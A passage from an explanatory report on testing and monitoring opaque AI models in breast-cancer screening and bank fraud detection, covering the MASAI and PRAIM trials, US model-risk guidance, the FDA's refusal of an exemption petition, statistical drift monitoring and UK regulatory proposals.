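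According to Lyth and colleagues, Transpara scored each scan from 0 to 98, based on the most suspicious spot it found, and then converted this into a score from 1 to 10. Only scans scoring 10 still went to two radiologists, so more than nine in ten women had their scans read by one radiologist instead of two. The trial team therefore checked early whether detection had fallen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.052), but it was good evidence against a decline.

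The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure because the researchers had to follow the women for two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so the harm of missing more of them would outweigh the radiologists' time saved. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was the same.

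### Why MASAI did not establish a 12% reduction

The widely reported 12% reduction comes from the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates, 1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, put the figure in the headline of its announcement, *MASAI RCT* (2026). Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that the software reduces interval cancers by 12%, and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also presented the reduction as an achievement of the method. Lund University announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which correctly describes the numbers counted in the trial, but those numbers do not show that the software caused the difference.

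With counts this small, chance matters a great deal. The uncertainty in a ratio of two rare events can be approximated on a logarithmic scale:

1. The natural logarithm of the ratio is −0.129.
2. Its standard error is √(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.151.
3. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × 0.151 ≈ 0.297 in each direction, from −0.426 to 0.168.
4. Converting back gives a ratio between 0.65 and 1.18, the same interval that Gommers and colleagues reported.

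If two radiologists had read the scans of the women in the AI group instead, about 93 interval cancers would be expected. The confidence interval is compatible with AI lowering that number to about 61 or raising it to about 110.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. AI-supported screening would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates lay below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18, so it passed narrowly. To show a reduction, the whole confidence interval would have to lie below 1.00, and it doesn't. If the two procedures led to the same rate of interval cancers, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, accordingly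 calls the reduction nonsignificant.

A 12% reduction may well be real, but if the ratio stayed at 0.88, a trial would need about five times as many women, some 560,000, for the interval to exclude 1.00. The announcements also highlighted a 27% drop in aggressive interval cancers, from 59 to 43. The same calculation gives an interval of 0.49 to 1.08 for that ratio, so chance could explain this drop too.

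The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The figures imply that radiologists found 262 cancers in the group without AI and 338 in the AI group. With 93 interval cancers in each group, AI support would still have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%.

The value of finding those 76 extra cancers depends on whether they would have caused harm. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet the total was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the additional tumours would have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case unnecessary treatment harmed the women. According to the position paper, a benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive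 and had not reached the lymph nodes. Counting cancers at the women's next screening would provide a better answer, since early detection should leave fewer to find.

A screening programme short of radiologists needs to know whether it can cut readings by 44% without missing many more cancers. MASAI supports that within the chosen margin, whether or not the 12% reduction is real. A programme that would accept an increase of at most 10% could not draw the same conclusion, because the confidence interval extends to an 18% increase.

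The trial compared complete procedures, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks on suspicious spots or the way radiologists divided their attention. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, lists other limits: the trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and collected no data on ethnicity.

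### What PRAIM adds

A German study called PRAIM covered far more varied conditions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 461,818 women using machines from five manufacturers. The AI software came from Vara, a company whose staff helped conduct the study. The software tagged scans it classified as clearly normal and showed a warning if a radiologist was about to pass a scan it classified as highly suspicious.

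The radiologists' choice of viewer, rather than any assignment, determined which group a woman was in. Two radiologists read each scan, each using either Vara's viewer or the usual one, and the scan joined the AI group if at least one of them used Vara's. The radiologists could already see the "normal" tags in their worklist when they chose. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to the usual one for the rest, partly because Vara's at first could not zoom in on all four images at once. The AI group therefore received too many easy scans.

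The researchers learned of this habit while still collecting data. They judged that it had caused "severe selection bias" and replaced their original analysis. For each scan, they estimated the probability *p* that it would be in the AI group, given who read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They gave each scan in the AI group a weight of 1 − *p* and each scan in the control group a weight of *p*. If one pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 95 of 100 similar scans, those 95 count as 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 scans and the other five as 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. After weighting, the two groups contain the same mix of readers and tags.

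| Per 1,000 women | AI, unweighted | Control, unweighted | AI, weighted | Control, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group recalled 16% more women before the results were weighted, but slightly fewer afterwards. The weighted figures are more credible, because radiologists differ in how readily they recall women and some used the software much more than others. But since weighting reversed the direction of the result, the conclusion depends heavily on whether the weighting method was right.

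Eisemann and colleagues checked their choice in several ways. When they added age, breast density and screening round to the weights, the increase in detection stayed at 17.6%, and a comparison in which no effect should have appeared showed almost none. These checks make a large error unlikely, but they cannot rule out an unrecorded difference, such as a radiologist saving difficult scans for the viewer she knew best. MASAI's random assignment protects against such differences too.

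PRAIM also had a shorter follow-up, of at least 200 days, so the 2025 results don't include interval cancers or true sensitivity. Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that do not always become dangerous, accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. The study mainly provides evidence that such software can work with many kinds of machine and many radiologists without an obvious rise in recalls.

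### How American banks validate opaque models

No bank has published a test of a fraud model comparable to MASAI. American banks instead follow supervisory guidance on model risk, which three federal agencies revised on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, in force since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

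SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates by applying statistical, economic or financial theories. This includes a neural network that scores payments, but not a fixed rule that blocks any payment over a certain amount. SR 26-2 covers AI models other than generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which it excludes because they are new and changing quickly.

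Validation normally takes place before a bank first uses a model. Validators first assess the model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and choice of data. With a traditional model, they can check whether the theory makes sense. A credit model, for example, might assume that people with higher debts relative to their income are more likely to default. A network with millions of weights has no such theory to examine. SR 26-2 says that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in some cases.

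Benchmarking is a better substitute than interpretability measures. Interpretability measures include methods such as SHAP, which did not help fraud analysts in the experiments described earlier. Benchmarking means running another model on the same cases and comparing the results. If the second model is interpretable, the bank also learns how much accuracy it gains by accepting an opaque one, the figure Rudin wants companies to report.

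Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Validators may test the model on past periods not used in its training, or examine the cases where it made its largest errors. If errors exceed the bank's limits, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the model.

Blocked payments create the same gap here as in a silent trial. A bank could fill it by letting through a small random sample of low-value payments despite their high scores. In the earlier example, 800 of the 10,790 payments the model flagged were fraudulent. If the bank let 500 of the flagged payments through, it would expect about 37 frauds, enough to estimate the model's precision at 7%, to within about 2 percentage points. The bank would have to cover the losses from those frauds, but it would gain the only direct measure of how many honest customers it turns away.

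SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them corrected. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time would lack that independence. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

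Many banks buy their models, and the vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method. The guidance still expects the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. A bank can make this comparison without the vendor's help, using only the model's scores and later fraud reports. But validators will find the design much harder to judge if the vendor withholds the details, even if the model is simple.

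None of this is compulsory. SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to apply to smaller banks only if they depend heavily on complex models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, adds that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

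A bank could follow all of SR 26-2 and still treat its customers badly. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples, such as financial loss and errors in financial reports, mostly describe harm to the bank. They do not include harm such as an honest customer missing a train because the bank wrongly blocked a payment. Validators who want to catch that harm have to set their own limit on wrongful blocks.

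### Could monitoring replace some reviews?

In October 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to require less testing before some products go on sale. The petition, described in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), covered software that finds suspicious areas on scans, assesses how suspicious they are, or does both, as well as software that moves urgent scans up the queue. Under the proposal, a company that already had FDA clearance for one such product could sell others without a new 510(k) review. For queueing software, the earlier clearance had to be for queueing software too. In return, the company would have to monitor its products after launch, disclose more about them and make sure that users received training.

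Harrison.ai set out its case in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, published after the refusal. The company expects the United States to be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. The software it sells elsewhere looks for more than 100 findings on a scan, while its nine American clearances cover 13. It particularly objects to studies in which a group of radiologists reads the same scans with and without the software. These studies are expensive, and the company argues that they often differ from ordinary practice and that well-designed tests of the software alone could replace them.

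This argument has some merit, since patients whose chest X-rays wait overnight for a reader can be harmed by a lack of software as well as by software errors. But testing software alone may not be enough, because the results in MASAI depended on how radiologists used the scores. Harrison.ai would also have profited directly from the change.

Radiologists' organisations responded differently. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) set out ten conditions in case the FDA granted the petition with modifications. Under the conditions, a company's earlier clearance would have to be for the same type of product, similar technology and a related kind of scan, so clearance for a chest X-ray product would not count for one that reads three-dimensional CT scans. Makers would have to publish a summary of each product's performance and limitations, and sell only to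 hospitals that send results to an independent national registry. The FDA would audit the makers' monitoring, sometimes at random. The College runs such a registry and named it as an example, so it had an interest in that condition. It was more sympathetic to the petition on reader studies, and suggested that they might matter less if only people qualified to read scans on their own could use the software.

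The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption altogether. RSNA (2026) argued that radiology software can miss a finding or delay a diagnosis without any visible malfunction. A company's good results in mammography are weak evidence that its software can find lung nodules, because the patients, images and likely errors differ. The society also considered monitoring after launch too underdeveloped to replace a review. It wanted both hospitals and makers to report problems to the FDA, and makers to document every change to their software.

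The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it. The agency gave several reasons:

- An earlier clearance shows that one product met the standard. It does not show that the company will develop the next one competently, or even by the same process.
- Software that finds suspicious areas and software that scores an area chosen by the user need different tests, so experience with one does not carry over.
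- The company would have decided for itself which monitoring was sufficient, and the FDA would have had no procedure for evaluating its plan.
- Users cannot reliably notice when a change has made the software worse.

The last reason relates most closely to opacity. When the FDA considers exempting a type of device, one factor it weighs is whether users would readily detect harmful changes before anyone is hurt, or whether such changes would not materially increase the risk. The petition claimed that radiologists would notice faults in the images. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown at that point. If the software marks a spot on a mammogram, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the mark is right. A reliable explanation might help, but a heat map over the spot would not show whether the mark is right.

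The two sides also disagree about a statistic in the FDA's letter. The agency reported that, over several years, it had put every application for one type of product on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software, so the FDA concluded that experienced companies still submit inadequate evidence. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* suggests that if every applicant falls short, the FDA's expectations may be the problem. The statistic alone is not enough to show which side is right. According to Carey, it covers applications that eventually succeeded, so it would help to know how often a hold led a company to correct a real weakness in its product and how often it only produced more paperwork.

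The FDA suggested that companies seek approval in advance for planned changes to a model, which would spare them some repeat reviews. Harrison.ai replied that this would not make it easier to launch software that looks for many findings at once.

If the FDA had granted the petition, hospitals would have had to do more of the testing. The College's members pointed out that American insurers and public programmes pay radiology practices nothing extra for validating or monitoring AI. A large teaching hospital might be able to pay for a silent trial like London's itself, but most small practices would have to rely on the maker's claims.

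## Monitoring a model once it is in use

A model that passed all its tests can become less accurate later, even if nobody changes it. A hospital may buy a new scanner, a screening programme may start inviting younger women, and fraudsters keep looking for methods that get through. Hospitals and banks therefore have to keep checking a model while they use it. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), hospitals mostly do this by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may already have been harmed by the time a clinician notices a decline.

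### What staff can watch

| Signal | Example of a warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scans become brighter after a change of scanner | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Scores | The share of payments above the threshold doubles overnight | Errors that cancel out, such as more missed frauds and more false alarms |
| Outcomes | More cancers appear between screening rounds | Recent errors, and cases whose true answer nobody learns |
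| Overrides | Radiologists reject more of the software's marks | Mistakes that the radiologists also make or fail to notice |
| Subgroups | Sensitivity falls among women with dense breasts | Groups that are very small or that nobody recorded |

A model's inputs and scores are the quickest to check, because staff need neither the true answers nor any knowledge of how the model works. Changes in how often staff override the model are harder to interpret. If radiologists overrule the software less often than last year, the software may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking its results.

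All five signals describe groups of cases, so they can miss a single corrupted scan. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) points out that one unreadable image can produce a confident wrong prediction while the averages stay normal. A program has to check each scan for such faults before the model scores it.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A batch of new scans will always differ a little from a batch of old ones. Dolin and colleagues propose a hypothesis test to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce:

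*H*₀: *p*₀ = *p*₁

*H*₁: *p*₀ ≠ *p*₁

Here *p*₀ is the distribution of the inputs before the hospital started using the model, and *p*₁ is their distribution now. A program calculates a number *T* that measures the difference between the two batches of inputs and raises an alarm if *T* is above a critical value *c*. Staff choose *c* so that false alarms are rare.

Suppose a hospital uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare old and new scans by their average brightness. For every level of brightness, the program calculates the share of old scans and the share of new scans that are darker. *T* is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of the old scans and 55% of the new ones are darker than some level, and no other level gives a wider gap, *T* is 0.15. With 500 scans in each batch and a false-alarm rate of 5%, *c* is about 1.36 × √(2/500) = 0.086. The program raises an alarm because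 *T* is larger than *c*.

Brightness is only one summary of a scan's millions of pixels. The hospital could instead compare the lists of numbers that a network calculates from each scan. One suitable test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar the scans are within each batch with how similar they are across the two. Longer lists require more scans, and with too few the test can easily miss a real change.

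Testing more features also makes a false alarm more likely. If a bank tests 20 unrelated features every month, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm each month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false, since staff who investigate a false alarm every month will probably stop investigating.

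### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

The input test detects even trivial changes if the batches are large enough. With 100,000 scans in each batch, *c* falls to about 0.006, so a gap of one percentage point would set off the alarm.

A large change in the inputs is often harmless if their relation to the right answer stays the same, which is called covariate shift. For example, a screening programme that starts inviting younger women will receive different images, but the software may be just as accurate on them. Staff using a scorecard could look up whether the changed feature earns any points, whereas staff using an opaque model have to measure its performance again.

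It is more dangerous when a model starts making more mistakes and the checks on its inputs raise no alarm. Suppose criminals start persuading customers to make transfers themselves. The payments come from the customers' own phones, are for ordinary amounts, and look like payments the bank has always handled. More of them are now fraudulent (concept drift), but the model's inputs hardly change. Staff may also miss a change in the inputs because they are monitoring the wrong property. If they track the average brightness of scans, they could miss a software update that sharpens the edges in every scan but leaves the brightness the same, and nobody may know whether the network relies on edges.

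Sometimes only the frequency of true cases changes. If fraud doubles from one payment in 1,000 to two, 998 in every 1,000 payments are still honest, so an input test may find nothing. The model may also still rank the payments correctly. But payments scored at 3% are now fraudulent nearly 6% of the time, and the bank with a blocking threshold of 4.8% still lets them through. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predicted sudden kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates.

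### Testing for a loss of performance

Once staff know the true answers for enough cases, they can test performance directly. Dolin and colleagues write this test as:

*H*₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*

*H*₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*

*M*₀ is the model's performance before use, for example its sensitivity, and *M*₁ is its performance now. The tolerance *τ* is the largest drop in performance the hospital will accept, and choosing it is a medical decision. The input test has no such tolerance, so it can't distinguish a trivial change from an important one.

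A hospital can also test whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum, and it needs to do so if it resets *M*₀ every year. With a tolerance of 5 points, a model's sensitivity could drop from 90% to 86%, then 82%, then 78%, and the model would still pass each year. With a fixed minimum of 85%, it would fail in the second year.

Both tests use averages, so they can miss errors that move from one group of patients to another. Dolin and colleagues add a test that marks each prediction as right or wrong, then checks whether combinations of patient characteristics and right or wrong predictions have become more or less common. It could raise an alarm if the software got better for younger women and worse for older ones. A program can then search for the group whose accuracy fell most. The worst of many small groups will usually look bad by chance alone, so the hospital should confirm the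 fall on new patients from that group.

### A control chart for gradual drift

A model's performance often declines so slowly that no single week looks alarming. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to notice. Factories have long used these charts, and researchers have tried them on the inputs of medical AI.

Suppose software normally flags 7.0% of the scans at a screening service, and the weekly figure varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. The service wants to detect a lasting rise of 0.5 points.

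1. Start the sum at zero.
2. Each week, subtract 7.25 from the percentage flagged. That is the normal 7.0 plus an allowance of 0.25, half the rise the service wants to notice.
3. Add the result to the sum. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds 2.0, which is four standard deviations.

| Week | Scans flagged | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
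| 1 | 7.1% | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.8% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 7.9% | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 7.5% | 0.25 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 8.0% | 0.75 | 2.55: alarm |

A simpler rule that triggers an alarm only when the weekly rate reaches 8.5%, three standard deviations above normal, would have missed this rise. With these settings, the running sum would give a false alarm about once in six years if nothing had changed, and would detect a lasting rise of 0.5 points after about eight weeks on average. The service also needs a second running sum to detect falls, because software that flags fewer scans may be missing cancers.

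### How many cancers it takes

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its software's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The number of confirmed cancers it needs is about:

*n* = [1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

The factor 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. At six cancers per 1,000 examinations, 69 cancers take some 11,500 examinations. Smaller falls take far more:

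| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cancers needed | Examinations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 11,500 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 42,000 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,471 | 245,000 |

These figures include no tolerance. If the hospital tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points and wants evidence of a greater loss, it has to distinguish 80% from 85%, which takes 342 cancers, or 57,000 examinations. Even in the easiest case, which takes 69 cancers, monitoring a group that makes up 5% of the women would require 230,000 examinations across the whole population.

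The hospital also cannot count all the cancers the software missed straight away. If a radiologist reads the scan too and finds a tumour that the software missed, the hospital learns of the miss within weeks. In Britain, a tumour that both missed may go undetected for up to three years. Until then, the software's sensitivity looks better than it is, and by the time the hospital has the full count, the maker may have replaced the version that made the mistakes.

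Hospitals can shorten the wait for the true answer by using a substitute, such as a laboratory result or a billing code. However, a change in billing practice could then look like a change in the model. Dolin and colleagues also discuss having experts label only the most informative cases, such as scans on which several models disagree, but experts can't label a tumour that does not yet show on the scan.

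### Late fraud reports and blocked payments

Banks collect true cases much faster. The bank mentioned earlier handles 4.2 million payments a day, 0.08% of them fraudulent, so 69 frauds occur in about half an hour. But one gang may have committed many of them, and customers may not report them for weeks.

A bank can allow for the delay by comparing payments of the same age. Suppose customers reported 40 frauds within 14 days for one week's payments in January, and 100 eventually. If they report 60 within 14 days for a week's payments in April, the bank has reason to worry, even though 60 is below January's final total. It should first check whether reporting has become easier, for example through a new button in its app.

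The bank cannot find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent by waiting, because blocked payments never produce a fraud report. In the earlier example of a million payments, customers will eventually report the 200 frauds that the model missed, but the bank cannot count the 800 frauds among the 10,790 payments it flagged, so it doesn't know the model's sensitivity.

The random sample of released payments used to estimate a model's precision can also fill this gap. If the bank releases 1% of the flagged payments, about 108, it can expect reports of about eight frauds. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 800 frauds caught and a sensitivity of 800 ÷ (800 + 200) = 80%. With only eight frauds, the estimate of 800 could easily be off by half, so the bank would need to combine results from several million payments.

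The eight frauds cost the bank €1,600, at €200 each. The bank also avoids blocking about 100 honest customers, which saves it €1,000 at €10 each, so the sample's net cost to the bank is €600 per million payments. Each wrongful block would also cost the customer €30. Counting that, the sample produces a net saving of €2,400, which is another sign that the bank's threshold is too low.

The sample of payments that the bank releases has to be random, or fraudsters could work out which payments will be in it. If the bank releases only small payments to limit its losses, it learns nothing about large ones.

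A hospital can check the software by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans it cleared, much as customs officers can open a sample of cleared containers. It cannot send a woman whose scan looks suspicious home to see whether she develops cancer.

### What happens in practice

In a review of reporting gaps published in *NPJ Digital Medicine* in October 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues examined FDA documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. They found that 9.0% described a prospective study for surveillance after launch. Dolin and colleagues cite this finding as showing that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for such surveillance. A maker may monitor its product without mentioning it in these documents, so the figure measures disclosure better than practice. It also excludes devices authorised since 2023.

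The FDA collects reports of harm in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or inaccurate. The reports also leave out the size and make-up of the model's training data, so readers cannot tell whether a patient belonged to a group with few examples in that data.

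*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023 had reports of adverse events, and that makers recalled 5.8%. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared through the 510(k) procedure. AI devices may be safer, but people may also fail to report their errors, because software that overlooks a tumour, unlike a broken pump, appears to work normally.

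Hospitals send the software's results to Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry, along with the radiologists' findings and details of the scan. They can then see how often the software and the radiologists agree, and compare their figures with those of other hospitals, without relying on anyone to notice an error. If agreement drops at one hospital, the cause may be a local scanner. If it drops everywhere after an update, the update is more likely to be the cause. Agreement doesn't prove that either the software or the radiologist is right, particularly if the radiologist saw the software's result first.

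Most measurements of drift come from researchers who ran models on old records. Guan and colleagues describe a study that tested four models on 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland from 2016 to 2018. The models predicted which patients would die in hospital and could remain effective for more than a year after training before gradually declining. Another study found strong evidence of decline in five models that predicted the risks of heart surgery in the UK, but these models, like the four tested on the Maryland records, did not read images.

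In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising spurious alarms. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 and attributed the model's drift to changes in the patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. At 24 American hospitals with the same model, Wong and colleagues counted 43% more alerts a day, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. Many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill, so the increase does not show how many alerts were wrong, but it would have justified an investigation at any of these hospitals.

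### What to do after an alarm

When a model suddenly fails, staff should first check the data. A missing field or a wrongly configured scanner can be the cause, and fixing either is quicker and safer than changing the model.

If the model still ranks cases well, raising the threshold may be enough to stop a surge in false alarms, though the model will then miss more cases. This partly worked in the London trial of Google's mammography software. But changing the threshold can't fix a model that has begun to give healthy patients higher scores than sick ones.

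The hospital or bank can also roll back to the previous version of the model, which works when an update caused the problem. If the patients or the fraudsters have changed, the older version will probably do no better. A bank needs to keep its rules and data formats compatible with the old version, or the rollback may cause a second failure.

Retraining can adapt a model to new conditions once there are enough recent cases with known answers, but it can also damage what the model already does well. A network retrained mostly on scans from a new machine may get worse at reading scans from the old one or at recognising a rare tumour. Guan and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, and one remedy they suggest is to include old cases in the new training data. Developers should pay special attention to rare diseases and small groups when they retest the model.

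Some models update themselves as new cases arrive. Dolin and colleagues object that such a model may follow random fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. Regulators also have no stable version to assess.

In the United States, a maker usually needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan allows the FDA to authorise certain changes in advance. FDA guidance asks for three things in the plan:

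- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks.

For example, a plan might allow a maker to retrain its mammography software for a new scanner and release the new version without another review, provided that sensitivity stays above 88% and specificity above 95% on a fixed set of test cases. The maker would still need a review to extend the software to CT scans. The FDA recommended such plans when it refused Harrison.ai's petition, but they cover only the changes a maker foresaw. A plan written in 2019 for new scanners would not have covered changes made in response to the pandemic.

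### Investigating an incident without an explanation

Investigators can often find out what went wrong without understanding a model's reasoning, if the company has kept the right records. For each case, they need the input exactly as the model received it, the model version, the threshold, the score and the time. They also need a record of what staff saw and did. With these records, they can replay the case and change one thing at a time.

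Suppose a bank normally blocks 600 payments on a Tuesday morning, but one Tuesday morning it blocks 3,000. The night before, it installed a new version of its fraud model, adjusted the threshold and changed the supplier of its device data.

| What investigators replay | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same inputs in the same version | The scores differ from the log | Incomplete records, or a fault in the software around the model |
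| The same inputs in the previous version | Most of the extra payments pass | The new version |
| The same scores with the previous threshold | Most of the extra payments pass | The new threshold |
| Device data from the old supplier in the new version | Most of the extra payments pass | The new supplier's data |
| Each of these changes in turn | The payments stay blocked | A combination of changes, or a real wave of fraud |

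These replays do not require an explanation of the model, and neither did tracing the TuSimple crash to an outdated steering command.

Replaying a case is less useful when the fault lies in the model itself. If software gave a low score to a scan with a visible tumour, a replay will normally produce the same low score. Investigators can edit the scan to find a change that raises the score, such as removing a bright mark from a corner. They still may not know which other patients face the same danger, so they have to test more scans with similar marks. An interpretable model would give them a better idea of which scans to check.

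Replays also fail when the records are incomplete. A fraud model may use a summary of a customer's links to other accounts that changes daily. If investigators rebuild the summary a month later, it may include frauds that nobody knew about when the model scored the payment. A hospital may keep the original scan but not the resized copy that the software received. Some makers run their models on their own servers, so a hospital can replay a case only if the maker has kept the old version and cooperates.

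Keeping every log is risky because the logs contain medical images or payment histories that thieves could steal. Data protection law also limits how long companies may keep them. But a hospital that deletes its logs after a year will have none to replay if a woman learns, two years after her screening, that the software may have missed her cancer.

### The UK Commission's proposals

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a press release from the country's medical-device regulator, summarises the main ones. The Commission wants the regulator to monitor AI devices throughout their working life instead of relying on a single approval. It also proposes staged authorisation, in which hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision,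 and the maker would receive fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early stage could take place at healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI. Makers would have ways to report declining performance, and those that broke the law could face fines. According to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), makers should also keep monitoring how their products perform in different patient groups. The Commission also recommends change control plans, which the FDA already uses, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*.

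In the Commission's call for evidence, 65% of the self-selected respondents said that more needed to be done about surveillance after launch.

Staged authorisation suits products whose errors soon become apparent, but it would be harder to apply to breast screening. A supervised stage with 10,000 women would include about 60 cancers, too few to test reliably whether sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%, and some missed cancers would not appear for years. The regulator would have to either require a much larger supervised stage or grant full authorisation before it knew how many cancers the software missed.

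The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but this did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the regulator promised draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026 and a detailed timetable by spring 2027, but committed only to exploring staged authorisation. The new enforcement powers are also only to be explored, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The government made a firmer promise of a public tool for looking up adverse incidents involving medical devices. The tool will be only as informative as the reports in it, a weakness it shares with the American database.

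The third phase of AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies already test AI devices under the regulator's supervision, will concentrate on surveillance after launch, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). A health bill would also let ministers create a licensing system in which the regulator could assess devices itself instead of relying on outside certification bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

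Hospitals would have to do much of the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said in the press release that the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems for it.

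## Human review and referral of uncertain cases

Monitoring finds faults that affect many cases, but a single wrong output usually takes effect unless a person notices it first. Hospitals, banks and regulators therefore rely heavily on human review. In experiments, though, reviewers often follow a model's mistakes and sometimes reject correct outputs.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, enough time to examine it, the authority to overrule the output, and feedback on which decisions were right.

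| | Radiologist with a mammogram | Fraud analyst with a queue | Dispatcher with 300 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The images, and often earlier ones | Payment details, most of which the model has already used | The plans, and knowledge of the roads and drivers |
| Time | About two minutes | About a minute | 12 seconds per route, if all must leave within the hour |
| Authority | Decides on recall, sometimes with colleagues | Approves or declines within the bank's rules | Can change a route, but may have to answer for late deliveries |
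| Feedback | Weeks after a recall, up to years after a missed cancer | Late fraud reports on approved payments, usually nothing on declined ones | The same day, from drivers |

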